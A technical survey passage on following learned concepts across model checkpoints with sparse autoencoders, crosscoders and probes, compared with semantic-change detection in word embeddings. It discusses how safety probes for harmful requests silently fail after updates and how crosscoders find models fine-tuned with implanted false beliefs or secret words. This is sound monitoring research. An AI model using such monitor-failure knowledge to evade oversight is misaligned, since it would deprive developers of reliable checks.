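ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list f has one entry per feature, and usually has several times as many entries as the layer has coordinates. Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of feature i. Training reduces the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² while keeping most entries of f at zero. The method assumes that networks store more features than they have coordinates by letting the features' directions overlap, which works as long as few features are active at once.

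A developer could follow a feature by training one autoencoder per checkpoint and pairing the features whose directions are most similar. But the features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work in which two autoencoders trained on the same Llama-3-8B data shared only 30% of their features. If two autoencoders trained on an unchanged network differ this much, a missing match at a new checkpoint is weak evidence that the network has lost the feature.

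Good reconstruction doesn't solve the problem. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves this for a purely linear autoencoder whose directions, the columns of W, are perpendicular and have length 1. For any rotation Q, the directions WQ give the same reconstruction, because

(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

The rotation changes the feature values from z to Qᵀz. After a 45° rotation, a concept that one feature represented alone is spread equally over two. A probe that reads all the features can still recover the whole concept, but a readout of the original feature alone captures only part of it. In a real autoencoder, the sparsity requirement limits such rotations.

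A feature in one dictionary may also correspond to many features in another. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tested this on graphs of how features affect one another. When each feature was matched to only one counterpart in a dictionary from another seed, the transferred graph scored 0.246 for how well it reproduced the original, where 1 is perfect. Allowing up to 32 counterparts raised the score to 0.568.

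### How a crosscoder works

Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024. A crosscoder takes the activations h_c for the same token at every checkpoint c, computes a single list of feature values, and rebuilds each checkpoint's activation with separate directions:

f = σ(Σ_c W_enc^c h_c + b_enc)

ĥ_c = W_dec^c f + b_dec^c

Here σ is ReLU or another function that sets most entries to zero. In the original version, training minimises

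loss = Σ_c ‖h_c − ĥ_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ^c‖

The second term is an L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its value times the length of its direction. If a feature is of no use at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero. For two checkpoints, the usual summary is

relative decoder norm = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

A value near 0 means that the feature belongs to the old checkpoint, near 1 to the new one, and near 0.5 to both.

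Take a layer with two coordinates and two features:

| Feature | Old direction | New direction | Relative decoder norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons requests | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0.5 |
| Chat formatting | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

For an input with feature values 1.5 and 2, the crosscoder rebuilds the old activation as 1.5·(2, 0) = (3, 0) and the new one as 1.5·(0, 2) + 2·(1, 0) = (2, 3). The weapons feature counts as shared even though its direction has turned by 90° and a frozen probe would fail. The developer therefore has to check the angle between the two directions as well as their lengths.

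These directions also follow the rule for steering directions, not the rule for probes. To get a probe, the developer can label a large set of texts by whether the feature is active and fit a linear probe at the new checkpoint.

### What happens to features during pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, fitted such probes to check their crosscoders. Across 32 checkpoints of the open model Pythia-160M, the correlation between a feature's probe error and the length of its direction averaged −0.87, so a feature was usually easier to read when its direction was longer.

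They followed up to 98,304 features in this model and 32,768 in Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to step 143,000. Most features began to form around step 1,000. Directions from before that point were nearly perpendicular to those after it. The directions then rotated gradually, and the final ones still resembled those from just after step 1,000. Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum, because 20 of the 32 checkpoints come from the first 10,000 steps, and a feature that lasts from step 1,000 to the end is present in only 66% of them.

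*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) describes a similar sequence in two Pythia models: many features appear early, a period of specialisation and decay follows, and then the features stabilise. An earlier study with sparse autoencoders, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), also found that most feature directions drifted substantially before levelling off. These results suggest that probes trained on late checkpoints may keep working as pretraining continues on similar data. They may not apply to fine-tuning, which often changes the data and the objective.

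Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when features affect the model's behaviour. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. For each feature they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how much removing the feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb form in sentences such as "The keys are". They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total:

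relative indirect effect at c = |IE_c| / Σ |IE|

where the sum runs over the checkpoints. The table shows three Pythia features, with checkpoints named by the number of tokens the model had seen.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

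Influence shifted from features for particular word fragments to features for grammatical groups. Pythia's accuracy passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then levelled off, but the important features kept changing. In BLOOM, some features for a single language were replaced by features that responded to several. The feature labels are partly subjective because people wrote them after looking at the texts that activated each feature most.

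The crosscoder gives each feature one value per input, shared by all checkpoints, so a network that gradually generalised a detector would appear to drop one feature and gain another. The table therefore doesn't show that any one feature became more general. The relative indirect effect measures whether the network still uses a feature, which decoder norms can't. But it ignores the sign of the effect, so a feature that supported the right answer at one checkpoint and the wrong one at the next could still count as shared.

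### When the output weights change instead

A network's behaviour can also change because its last step maps activations to outputs differently. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which has one row of weights per token and turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. They fitted a crosscoder to these rows instead of to activations, so they needed only the saved weights. They used 32 checkpoints from each of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, and the dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance.

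In Pythia, the output matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", the activation from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B led to the wrong verb, "is", with that checkpoint's own output matrix, but to "are" with the final one. The activation already contained the information about number, but the early output weights did not express it. When a concept appears or disappears in a model's answers, the activations may therefore not have changed. Developers can check this quickly, without any training, by swapping the output matrices of two checkpoints.

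### Which features new training disturbs

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as the result of features turning or changing length. They measure how cleanly a layer represents a feature with direction φᵢ by its allocated capacity:

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ·φⱼ)²

Suppose a layer has two features of length 1. If they are perpendicular, each has a capacity of 1. If one turns until the angle between them is 60°, both capacities fall to 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Had they stayed perpendicular, the shrinking would have left its capacity at 1. Later layers can't undo a loss of capacity, but if capacity stays full and only the readout is out of date, refitting restores the readout.

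Masip and colleagues also derive which features move in a small linear model that learns a new task by gradient descent. With learning rate η and a readout w for the new task, the expected change in a feature's direction is

Δφᵢ = −η (Σⱼ (w·φⱼ) Mᵢⱼ − βᵢ) w

where Mᵢⱼ is the average product of the values of features i and j in the new data, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's value and the correct answer. If a feature never fires in the new data, M and β are both zero for it, and its direction stays where it is. The largest changes affect features that fire often and predict the opposite answer from before. Weight decay, a common training setting that steadily shrinks weights, can make even unused features fade.

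This is consistent with Duan's finding that personal-information probes are fragile, since some of his fine-tuning targeted such information. But many features in a deep network depend on the same weights, so a concept's representation can still move even if the concept is absent from the new data. Masip and colleagues also applied crosscoders to an image network that learned the classes of CIFAR-10 in sequence.

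### Using an old dictionary after an update

Training a dictionary is expensive, so developers would like to reuse one. Tests in 2024 had mixed results. A dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B explained 61% of the variance in the chat version's activations, while one trained on the chat version explained 69%. These figures exclude the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, which the base dictionary could not reconstruct. Retraining it on 5 million tokens, instead of the original 800 million, largely fixed the problem. For the first Gemma 2B, a dictionary trained on the base version failed on the chat version, whose weights differed unusually strongly from the base version's.

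*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) gives newer figures for pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. An existing dictionary left 1.1% of the variance unexplained on the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, 2.4% after a pruning method called Wanda removed half the weights, and 7.7% after removing the smallest weights instead. Removing the smallest weights also reduced the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5, so many features had stopped firing even though the reconstruction still looked good. Pruning is meant to preserve what a network already does, so these results may be too optimistic for further training.

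Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, tested checkpoints that their crosscoder had not been trained on. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The team trained each crosscoder on a 1.5-billion-parameter student before and after distillation, together with its teacher. Because a crosscoder gives each feature one value shared by all the models, that value can't show which model makes the feature fire. To address this, they used a "swap readout", which puts one checkpoint's activation into both student inputs and leaves the teacher's input unchanged. It reconstructed the students about as well as the usual method did, including a student from a different stage of training.

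Across three teachers, 98.2–99.6% of frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%, and no feature appeared or disappeared. Yet about one in ten of the features active on a given token changed. A feature can therefore keep a stable firing rate while the tokens it fires on change. For example, a feature may fire on 1,000 tokens both before and after training, but 100 of those tokens may be different.

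### Shared features that look new

The L1 penalty can make an old concept look like a new one. Suppose a feature has the value 1 whenever a concept is present, and the concept's true direction has length 0.5 at the old checkpoint and 2 at the new one. For a direction of true length t, the crosscoder learns the decoder length r that minimises (t − r)² + λr, which is t − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, the learned lengths are 1.5 at the new checkpoint and 0 at the old one. The relative decoder norm is then 1 instead of 0.8, so the concept appears to be absent from the old checkpoint.

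Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which other features reconstruct the concept at the old checkpoint, so that the concept's own feature looks new. To detect both, they find the scale at which the new direction best explains the old activations:

β_old = Σ f (d_new·h_old) / (Σ f² ‖d_new‖²)

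Dividing by the same quantity for the new activations gives a ratio near 0 for a truly new feature and near 1 for a shared one. Repeating the calculation on the crosscoder's old reconstruction and on its old error shows which of the two problems is responsible.

Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. An L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most failed this test. Most chat-only features passed when the crosscoder used BatchTopK instead, which has no penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs. The researchers then took the BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 top-ranked features, added the more chat-specific half to the base model's activations, and ran the chat model's later layers on the result. This shrank the gap to the chat model's predictions by 50% over the first few tokens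 of a reply. Adding the other half instead shrank it by 6%.

The dictionary was still incomplete. Over full replies, the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all the crosscoder's features together. A concept missing from the dictionary may therefore still be present in the network.

### Small changes and very large activations

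Narrow fine-tuning may change behaviour through shifts that are too small and rare to affect the reconstruction error much. A standard crosscoder then fills its dictionary with common features and misses the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a second target, the difference between the two activations:

delta loss = ‖(h_new − h_old) − (W_new − W_old) f_Δ‖²

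Here W_new and W_old hold the feature directions at the two checkpoints, and f_Δ contains only the 80% of features that the method reserves for differences, so the other 20% can't represent the change. The training text includes replies by the old and new models to ordinary prompts, which makes the differences easier to find.

They tested this on ten models with implanted behaviours, such as false beliefs or a secret word. For each model, they added or subtracted the directions of the three reserved features with the strongest bias towards the fine-tuned model. This reliably changed the implanted behaviour, while features from earlier crosscoders had weaker effects. The method finds what changed most, which may not be the concept a developer wants to monitor.

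Delisle and Tan found the opposite problem: a very large component dominates the dictionary. In the middle layers of many language models, a few very large activations put 70–99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. Autoencoders trained with different seeds reconstructed this component from different sets of features. In the worst-affected models, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

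The same component makes reconstruction look too good. If it accounts for a share w₁ of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ total unexplained share / (1 − w₁)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, an autoencoder that explained 99.96% of the total variance left 33% of the rest unexplained. The high scores of reused dictionaries may partly reflect this effect.

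Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove the dominant component before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An L1 penalty also helped, but it causes the artefacts that Minder and colleagues found. BatchTopK alone did not make the top features stable. BatchTopK with the dominant component removed at each checkpoint is therefore a reasonable choice for a crosscoder, although none of these studies tested that combination. Even after the correction, only 44–68% of all features recurred, so a developer should train at least two crosscoders and check that both find the concept.

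### If a feature's instances change

A crosscoder gives each feature one value per input, which is the same for every checkpoint. Minder and colleagues' method therefore can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now fires on different inputs, which they describe as an open problem.

Suppose a sample contains 90 clearly harmful requests and 10 questions about past data breaches. The old network represents only the 90 as harmful, with a component of length 1 along a fixed harm direction, while the new network does so for all 100. The total squared length of this component over both checkpoints is 90 + 100 = 190. The crosscoder could handle the change in several ways:

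| What the crosscoder learns | Harm feature's value on breach questions | Relative decoder norms | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second harm feature, for breach questions only | 0 | 0.50 and 1 | 0 |
| A tilt in an existing feature for the topic of data breaches | 0 | 0.50 and 0.59 | 0 |
| One harm feature for all 100 inputs | 0.5 | 0.51 | 4.9 |
| No change | 0 | 0.50 | 10 |

In the first case, the new feature's direction is parallel to the harm feature's, which distinguishes it from a feature for an unrelated new concept. In the second, the topic feature's direction changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), where the first coordinate is harm. The topic feature counts as shared, and only its new overlap with the harm direction shows the change. In the third, the encoder averages the two checkpoints, so the breach questions get half the normal value at both. In this case and the final one, the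 error is at most 5% of the harm component and a much smaller share of the whole layer.

Ge and colleagues argue that crosscoders should neither merge unrelated features nor split identical ones, because both would make reconstruction less efficient. A concept that keeps 90% of its instances lies between these cases. They found occasional splits among very active features whose firing patterns differed slightly, which suggests that such a concept could split in two when the disputed examples are common. When they are rare, a second feature may not reduce the total error enough for the crosscoder to learn it. Inspecting features by their strongest examples, as Ge and colleagues did for their automatic labels, is also likely to miss inputs where a feature activates at half its normal value.

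Their crosscoder does let a feature widen or narrow between checkpoints. A feature with the shared value z is active at checkpoint c only if z‖d^c‖ exceeds a threshold t, so a longer direction d^c lets it fire on more inputs. But the inputs that activate it at one checkpoint must then include all those that activate it at the other, so the feature can't lose weapons requests while gaining breach questions.

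The swap readout is more flexible. In the example, a breach question gets a harm value of 0 with the old activation in both inputs and 1 with the new activation in both. But the method relies on the checkpoints having similar coordinates, and the student activations in the study by Yu, Ye and colleagues differed by only 7–12% of their length. If the harm direction had turned by 90°, each activation would match only one of the two encoders, and every harmful request would get half its proper value. Fitting an alignment map before training the crosscoder could avoid this.

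## How well alignment detects words whose meaning is known to have changed

Words are a useful test of alignment because there is an independent record of which ones changed their meaning. Few experiments on neural networks have such a record for concepts. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from the other words that occur near it in a collection of texts (a corpus). Researchers can learn one set of vectors from nineteenth-century books and another from modern ones, align the two sets, and check whether the words that still differ are the ones that people judge to have changed. A good alignment should remove differences unrelated to meaning while preserving those that reflect a change in it.

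### One set of vectors per decade

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, used this method:

1. Train word vectors on each decade's texts. One of their training methods, word2vec, adjusts the vectors until they predict which words occur near each other.
2. Rotate each decade's vectors onto the next decade's by orthogonal Procrustes, since separate training runs can produce differently rotated spaces.
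3. Measure the cosine distance between a word's two vectors, which is 1 minus their cosine. The remaining distance counts as the word's change of meaning.

They then listed the ten words in English fiction whose 1900s and 1990s vectors were farthest apart. They judged seven of the ten changes found with word2vec to be genuine. For example, the nearest neighbours of "wanting" included "lacking" and "deficient" in the 1900s, but "wanted" and "wishing" in the 1990s. One false alarm was "romance", which made the list because the scanned covers of novels sometimes carried advertisements. A method based on compressed word counts found only four genuine changes. Its list included "male", which had kept its meaning but now appeared in discussions of gender equality.

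The ten-word test is small. Hamilton and colleagues also checked 28 documented shifts, and on the largest English corpus word2vec correctly identified the direction of all of them. But that test measures the similarity between two words within each decade, so it needs no alignment. By the same measure, the Chinese word for "virus" moved closer to the word for "computer" between 1950 and 1999, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between similarity and time.

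### Apparent change in shuffled texts

Hamilton and colleagues also reported that rare words change faster than common ones. Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, tested whether this was a fact about language or a product of the method. They shuffled a century of English fiction so that each "decade" contained text from all ten. No word can change its meaning between such decades, yet the average change scores were still clearly above zero. They were lower than in the real texts, so the method does detect some real change. But the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was nearly the same in the real texts (−0.748) and the shuffled ones (−0.747). In a regression, frequency explained 67% of the variation in change scores for the real texts and 56% for the shuffled ones.

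A short proof in the same paper explains why the distance never falls to zero. Suppose a word's meaning is fixed, and a program learns its vector from two independent samples of text. Scale both vectors, x and y, to length 1. Then

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y = 2 × cosine distance

The expected value of the left side is twice the total variance of the vector from sample to sample, so

expected cosine distance = Σ Var(xᵢ)

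If each of 300 coordinates has a standard deviation of 0.03, the expected distance is 300 × 0.0009 = 0.27, even though the word's meaning has not changed. The program has fewer occurrences of a rare word to learn from, so the word's vector usually varies more and its meaning seems to change more. Any error in the alignment adds to this.

### Avoiding alignment with dated words

*Time-Out* (Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method called temporal referencing to avoid alignment error. The method merges the texts from all periods and attaches a date to each target word, so "computer" in a 1920s text becomes "computer_1920". When the same word occurs as a neighbour of another target word, it stays undated. A single training run then produces one vector per decade for each target word, all in the same space. The method relies on the neighbouring words keeping roughly the same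 meaning.

Subtracting the average distance in shuffled texts from the average in genuine ones gives an estimate of the real change. For word2vec vectors, this estimate was 0.033 with alignment and 0.059 with temporal referencing. For count-based vectors, which need no rotation, temporal referencing raised it only from 0.028 to 0.033. Most of the improvement for word2vec therefore seems to come from dropping the rotation.

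Another test simulated changes in meaning by gradually giving a word the contexts of another word. A word counted as changed if its largest jump fell in one of the middle four of six steps. Aligned word2vec detected 86% of changed words when the new sense was unrelated to the old one and 78% when it was related, compared with 91% and 78% for temporal referencing. The main weakness of alignment was false alarms. It classified 37% of stable words correctly, compared with 57% for temporal referencing and the 33% expected from picking one of the six steps at random.

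Temporal referencing also better separated real words that had changed from those that were stable. After alignment, the average distance was 0.47 for 13 words with a documented change and 0.34 for 19 words without one, a difference of 38%. With temporal referencing, the averages were 0.31 and 0.21, a difference of about 50%. But under either method, the stable words still showed about 70% as much apparent change, on average, as the changed words.

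### Human judgements in four languages

Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues ran a larger test as a public competition, *SemEval-2020 Task 1* (2020). They chose 156 words in English, German, Latin and Swedish, and used texts from an earlier and a later period for each language. For the three modern languages, they sampled up to 100 uses of each word per period. Annotators rated pairs of uses on a scale from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical meanings). An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses, so that pairs with high ratings mostly fell into the same group. For Latin, one annotator per word compared uses with dictionary definitions instead. In total, the annotators made about 100,000 judgements.

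The first subtask was to decide whether a word had gained or lost a sense. In the modern languages, a sense counted as gained if it occurred at most twice in the earlier sample and at least five times in the later one. The second subtask was to rank words by how much the proportions of their senses had changed, measured by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 (the same proportions) to 1 (no sense in common).

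| Word | Uses of each sense, earlier | Uses of each sense, later | Sense gained or lost? | Degree of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish *ledning* | 58, 0, 4, 0 | 52, 14, 5, 1 | Yes | 0.34 |
| German *Eintagsfliege* | 12, 45, 0, 1 | 85, 6, 1, 1 | No | 0.66 |

*Ledning* acquired a new sense, but its main sense still dominated. *Eintagsfliege* kept its two main senses, but the less common one became the more common. A concept in a network could change in either way, and a single change score would not distinguish the two kinds of change.

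Thirty-three teams took part. On the first subtask, *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020) achieved the best accuracy, 0.687, compared with 0.613 for a baseline built on word counts. It aligned the word vectors of the two periods with CCA and an orthogonal map, then measured cosines. On the second subtask, the best rank correlation with the human scores was 0.527, from Procrustes alignment and Euclidean distance. A team that used temporal referencing came second with 0.518, so the method's advantage in *Time-Out* did not appear here. The organisers had matched changed words with stable ones of similar frequency, yet some systems' scores still correlated with frequency at above 0.8.

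The test sets are too small to separate the leading systems. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026) calculate margins of error of up to 14–18 percentage points for accuracy in a single language. With 37 English words, a measured rank correlation of 0.5 could reflect a true value anywhere from 0.21 to 0.71. The human labels can also be wrong. The official label for the German word *Seminar* is "unchanged", but Phan-Tat and colleagues found strong evidence that its meaning had shifted from a university department towards courses.

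### Models trained to compare word uses

The best systems of 2020 gave each word one vector per period. Later systems use a language model to compute a separate vector for every occurrence of a word. The strongest of these in several comparisons is XL-LEXEME, published in 2023. It is a version of the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned on word-in-context data, which are pairs of sentences labeled by whether a word has the same meaning in both.

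*A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change* (Periti and Tahmasebi, 2024) scored each word by the average cosine distance over all pairs of an earlier and a later use. The table gives the rank correlations between these scores and the human scores.

| System | English | German | Swedish | Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best team of 2020, aligned vectors | 0.422 | 0.725 | 0.547 | 0.412 |
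| XLM-RoBERTa without fine-tuning | 0.444 | 0.264 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| XL-LEXEME | 0.886 | 0.839 | 0.812 | 0.231 |

Most of the improvement came from the fine-tuning, since the model without it did worse than the aligned vectors in three of the four languages. The comparison with 2020 is not quite fair, because Periti and Tahmasebi used only the occurrences that people had annotated, while the 2020 teams had to use the full texts. The best earlier result that Periti and Tahmasebi cite for a supervised model with the same distance measure was 0.757 for English.

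They also used models in place of the human annotators. GPT-4, which is far weaker than current language models, scored 0.818 at ranking English words by how much their meaning had changed, and XL-LEXEME scored 0.801. Both were far worse at identifying which meanings had changed. When they grouped a word's uses by sense, GPT-4 scored 0.340 and XL-LEXEME scored 0.273 on an index where 1 is a perfect match with the human grouping and 0 is chance.

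Averaging over all pairs can hide a change that affects only a few uses. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, instead measure the distance from each use to its nearest counterpart in the other period:

AMD(new → old) = average over new uses of the distance to the nearest old use

Suppose 10% of a word's new uses have a sense that did not exist before. Those uses are at a distance of 0.7 from their nearest old use, and all the others are at 0.1 from theirs. The average distance from new to old is then 0.16. The average from old to new is 0.10, because every old use still has a new use 0.1 away. The larger new-to-old average indicates that the word gained a sense rather than lost one.

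Pairing the uses one to one gave the best result with XL-LEXEME, an average correlation of 0.694 across seven languages, compared with 0.635 for averaging over all pairs. It also required reducing the vectors to a few principal components. These scores are for selected words. Goworek and Dubossarsky cite Umarova and colleagues (2025), who searched whole vocabularies and found that many of the highest-scoring words had changed topic rather than meaning.

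### What carries over to checkpoints

The split-half noise floor used for refitted probes measures the error from having few anchors, but not the drift that any further training would cause. The shuffled texts suggest a control for that drift:

1. Copy the old checkpoint and train the copy on a fresh sample of its earlier data, for as many steps as the real update.
2. Measure the concept in the copy with the same anchors, alignment method and readout as in the updated network.
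3. Count as evidence of a change only what exceeds the result for the copy.

This takes as much compute as the update itself. A control that takes less is to measure other concepts that nobody expects to change, as Tsatsos did with his 38 unrelated directions. These should be about as common as the monitored concept and have about as many anchors, as the SemEval organisers matched their stable words for frequency. Otherwise a rare concept may seem to have changed only because its estimate is noisier. The opposite bias is also possible. Hamilton and colleagues started each decade's word2vec vectors from the previous decade's, and they note that common words may then move further because they receive more training updates. Further training of a network also starts from the old weights, so common concepts may drift more for the same reason.

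One SemEval team used stable words as anchors, describing each word by its distances to them instead of aligning the two spaces. This resembles relative representations, which describe an input by its similarity to anchors. The system came within 0.001 of the best accuracy on the first subtask, detecting which words had gained or lost senses, but scored only 0.218 on ranking words by how much their meaning had changed.

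### Where the comparison breaks down

Most of the aligned word vectors came from separate training runs, whereas checkpoints of one network usually share much of their coordinate system. The large distances for stable words in *Time-Out* therefore probably overstate the noise between two checkpoints.

The source of the change also differs. In historical texts the language changes, and XL-LEXEME processes both periods with the same weights. Between checkpoints the network itself changes, even if the inputs stay the same. XL-LEXEME never has to align two networks, so its high scores are not evidence that alignment between networks works. The developer's task is easier in one respect, because a developer can run the same request through both checkpoints and see which inputs' representations have moved, whereas nobody can pair a sentence from 1850 with its exact counterpart from 1990.

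Finally, researchers can find a word's occurrences in both periods by its spelling, whatever it means in each, but a concept inside a network has no such identifier. The developer has to find the concept through labelled examples, and has no equivalent of spelling for finding the disputed ones.

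## Telling a concept that has moved from one whose meaning has changed

Two concepts that agree on most inputs are hard to distinguish using a network's activations. If further training replaces one with the other, many tests give only slightly worse results than before, which a developer can easily mistake for ordinary drift. A small example lets us compare the tests on the same changes.

### Six changes to one layer

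Suppose a layer has three coordinates. The first is +1 for requests that have concept A, such as the user intending harm, and −1 for the rest. The second does the same for a related concept B, such as the request mentioning a dangerous subject. The third is background, unrelated to either concept, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Half of all requests have A, half have B, and the first two coordinates match on 90% of requests. The other 10% are the disputed examples, such as a history student's question about a famous poisoning (B without A) or a request for a friendly letter meant to cheat a pensioner (A without B).

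The old probe reads the first coordinate and flags scores of 0.5 or more. The network's later layers read the same coordinate and refuse the request when it is positive. Further training then makes one of six changes:

- Rotation: a quarter turn moves A to the third coordinate and the background to the first. The later layers turn with it.
- Constant shift: the first coordinate rises by 2 for every request, and the later layers adjust.
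- Erasure: the first coordinate becomes 0 for every request. The later layers stay the same, so the network stops refusing.
- Replacement: the first coordinate now carries B, as the second still does. The later layers stay the same, so the network refuses whenever B is present.
- Exchange: A and B swap coordinates, and the later layers follow.
- Disuse: the activations stay the same, but the later layers ignore A and never refuse.

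The alignment map is a least-squares fit on plenty of unlabelled text, and the stitching layer is the same kind of map. The refitted probe is a least-squares fit to A's labels on randomly chosen anchors. For stitching, the table gives the share of requests that the joined network handles correctly, by refusing if A is present and answering if not. The causal test takes two requests that differ only in A, copies the value along the refitted direction from one to the other, and counts how often the network's decision changes. It then does the same for B.

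| Change | Frozen probe, AUC | CKA | Fitted map, R²_probe | New lower layers, old upper | Old lower layers, new upper | Refitted probe, AUC | Causal effect of A | Causal effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Rotation | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Constant shift | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Erasure | 0.50 | 0.99995 | 0.64 | 90% | 50% | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
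| Replacement | 0.90 | 0.99996 | 0.64 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |
| Exchange | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Disuse | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0% | 0% |

After a replacement or an exchange, the frozen probe reads B. A random request with A then outscores a random one without it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.90.

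CKA barely falls because, as in the earlier toy layer, the coordinate with the largest variance dominates it.

A and B have a correlation of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Once A is gone, the best linear estimate of the old score is therefore 0.8 times B, which explains 0.8² = 64% of the score's variance. The refitted probe also uses B as the best substitute, so an AUC of 0.90 looks like a mild decline even though the layer no longer contains A.

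Within the network, the exchange is a movement, because the network still has both concepts and refuses the same requests. But the old readout has switched from A to B without any warning. If the later layers hadn't adapted to the exchange, the refusals would have switched too, and the causal test would give 0% for A and 100% for B.

For the constant shift, every number in the table is perfect, but the old threshold now flags every request. Scoring the stored harmless prompts would reveal this. Shire and Kim also used the mean and spread of such prompts' scores after an update to predict the new false-positive rate. In 63 cases where they had fixed the prediction method in advance, 90.5% of the predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate.

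All of this assumes that the anchors include disputed examples in their natural proportion. If the developer tests only clear cases, where A and B agree, every AUC of 0.90 in the table becomes 1, every accuracy of 90% becomes 100%, and R²_probe rises from 0.64 to 0.96. Replacement then passes these tests almost perfectly. Even the causal test fails to detect replacement if the two requests in each pair differ in both A and B, because copying the value still changes the decision.

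In this example, replacing A with a concept that differs from it on a share r of requests lowers AUC by r. Duan's refitted probes recovered nearly all of their lost AUC, so fine-tuning is unlikely to have replaced a concept with one that differs on many of his test prompts. A replacement that differs on 1% of them would change AUC too little to show in his figures.

Some training makes information harder to read, even for refitted probes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes a network trained with extra objectives that kept certain information linearly readable. When training continued without those objectives, most of the gain in readability disappeared within 250 steps, as measured by probes refitted at every checkpoint. Applying the objectives on every tenth step preserved most of the gain.

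### How many anchors a change of meaning takes to detect

If further training changes the network's answer on a share r of inputs, n randomly chosen anchors all miss the change with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one changed input, this has to be at most 0.05, so

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

| Share of inputs that changed | Random anchors needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
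| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If none of 300 random anchors has changed, the developer can be 95% confident that r is below about 1%. A service that handles a million requests a day could still give up to about 10,000 changed answers a day.

These numbers are a minimum, because they hold only if the developer can always tell whether an example has changed. In a real network, every score moves a little. If this ordinary drift makes 1% of unchanged examples look changed, the developer has to distinguish a rate of about 2% from one of 1%. That takes roughly 1,600 random anchors if the chances of a false alarm and of a miss are to be 5% each.

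The developer needs far fewer examples if they are all requests on which A and B differ. If the change affects half of these requests, five examples give a 97% chance of including a changed one. Ten are enough even with the 1% drift. Raising an alarm when at least two of the ten have moved gives a false alarm 0.4% of the time and misses a real change 1% of the time.

This only works if the developer can name B. Someone who suspects that "intends harm" is turning into "mentions a dangerous subject" can write requests that separate the two, but those requests may not reveal a drift towards "is written in an angry tone". The developer also needs a definition precise enough to label the disputed examples, which a short definition usually leaves open. Random anchors are less efficient but don't depend on guessing the right alternative, so it makes sense to use both.

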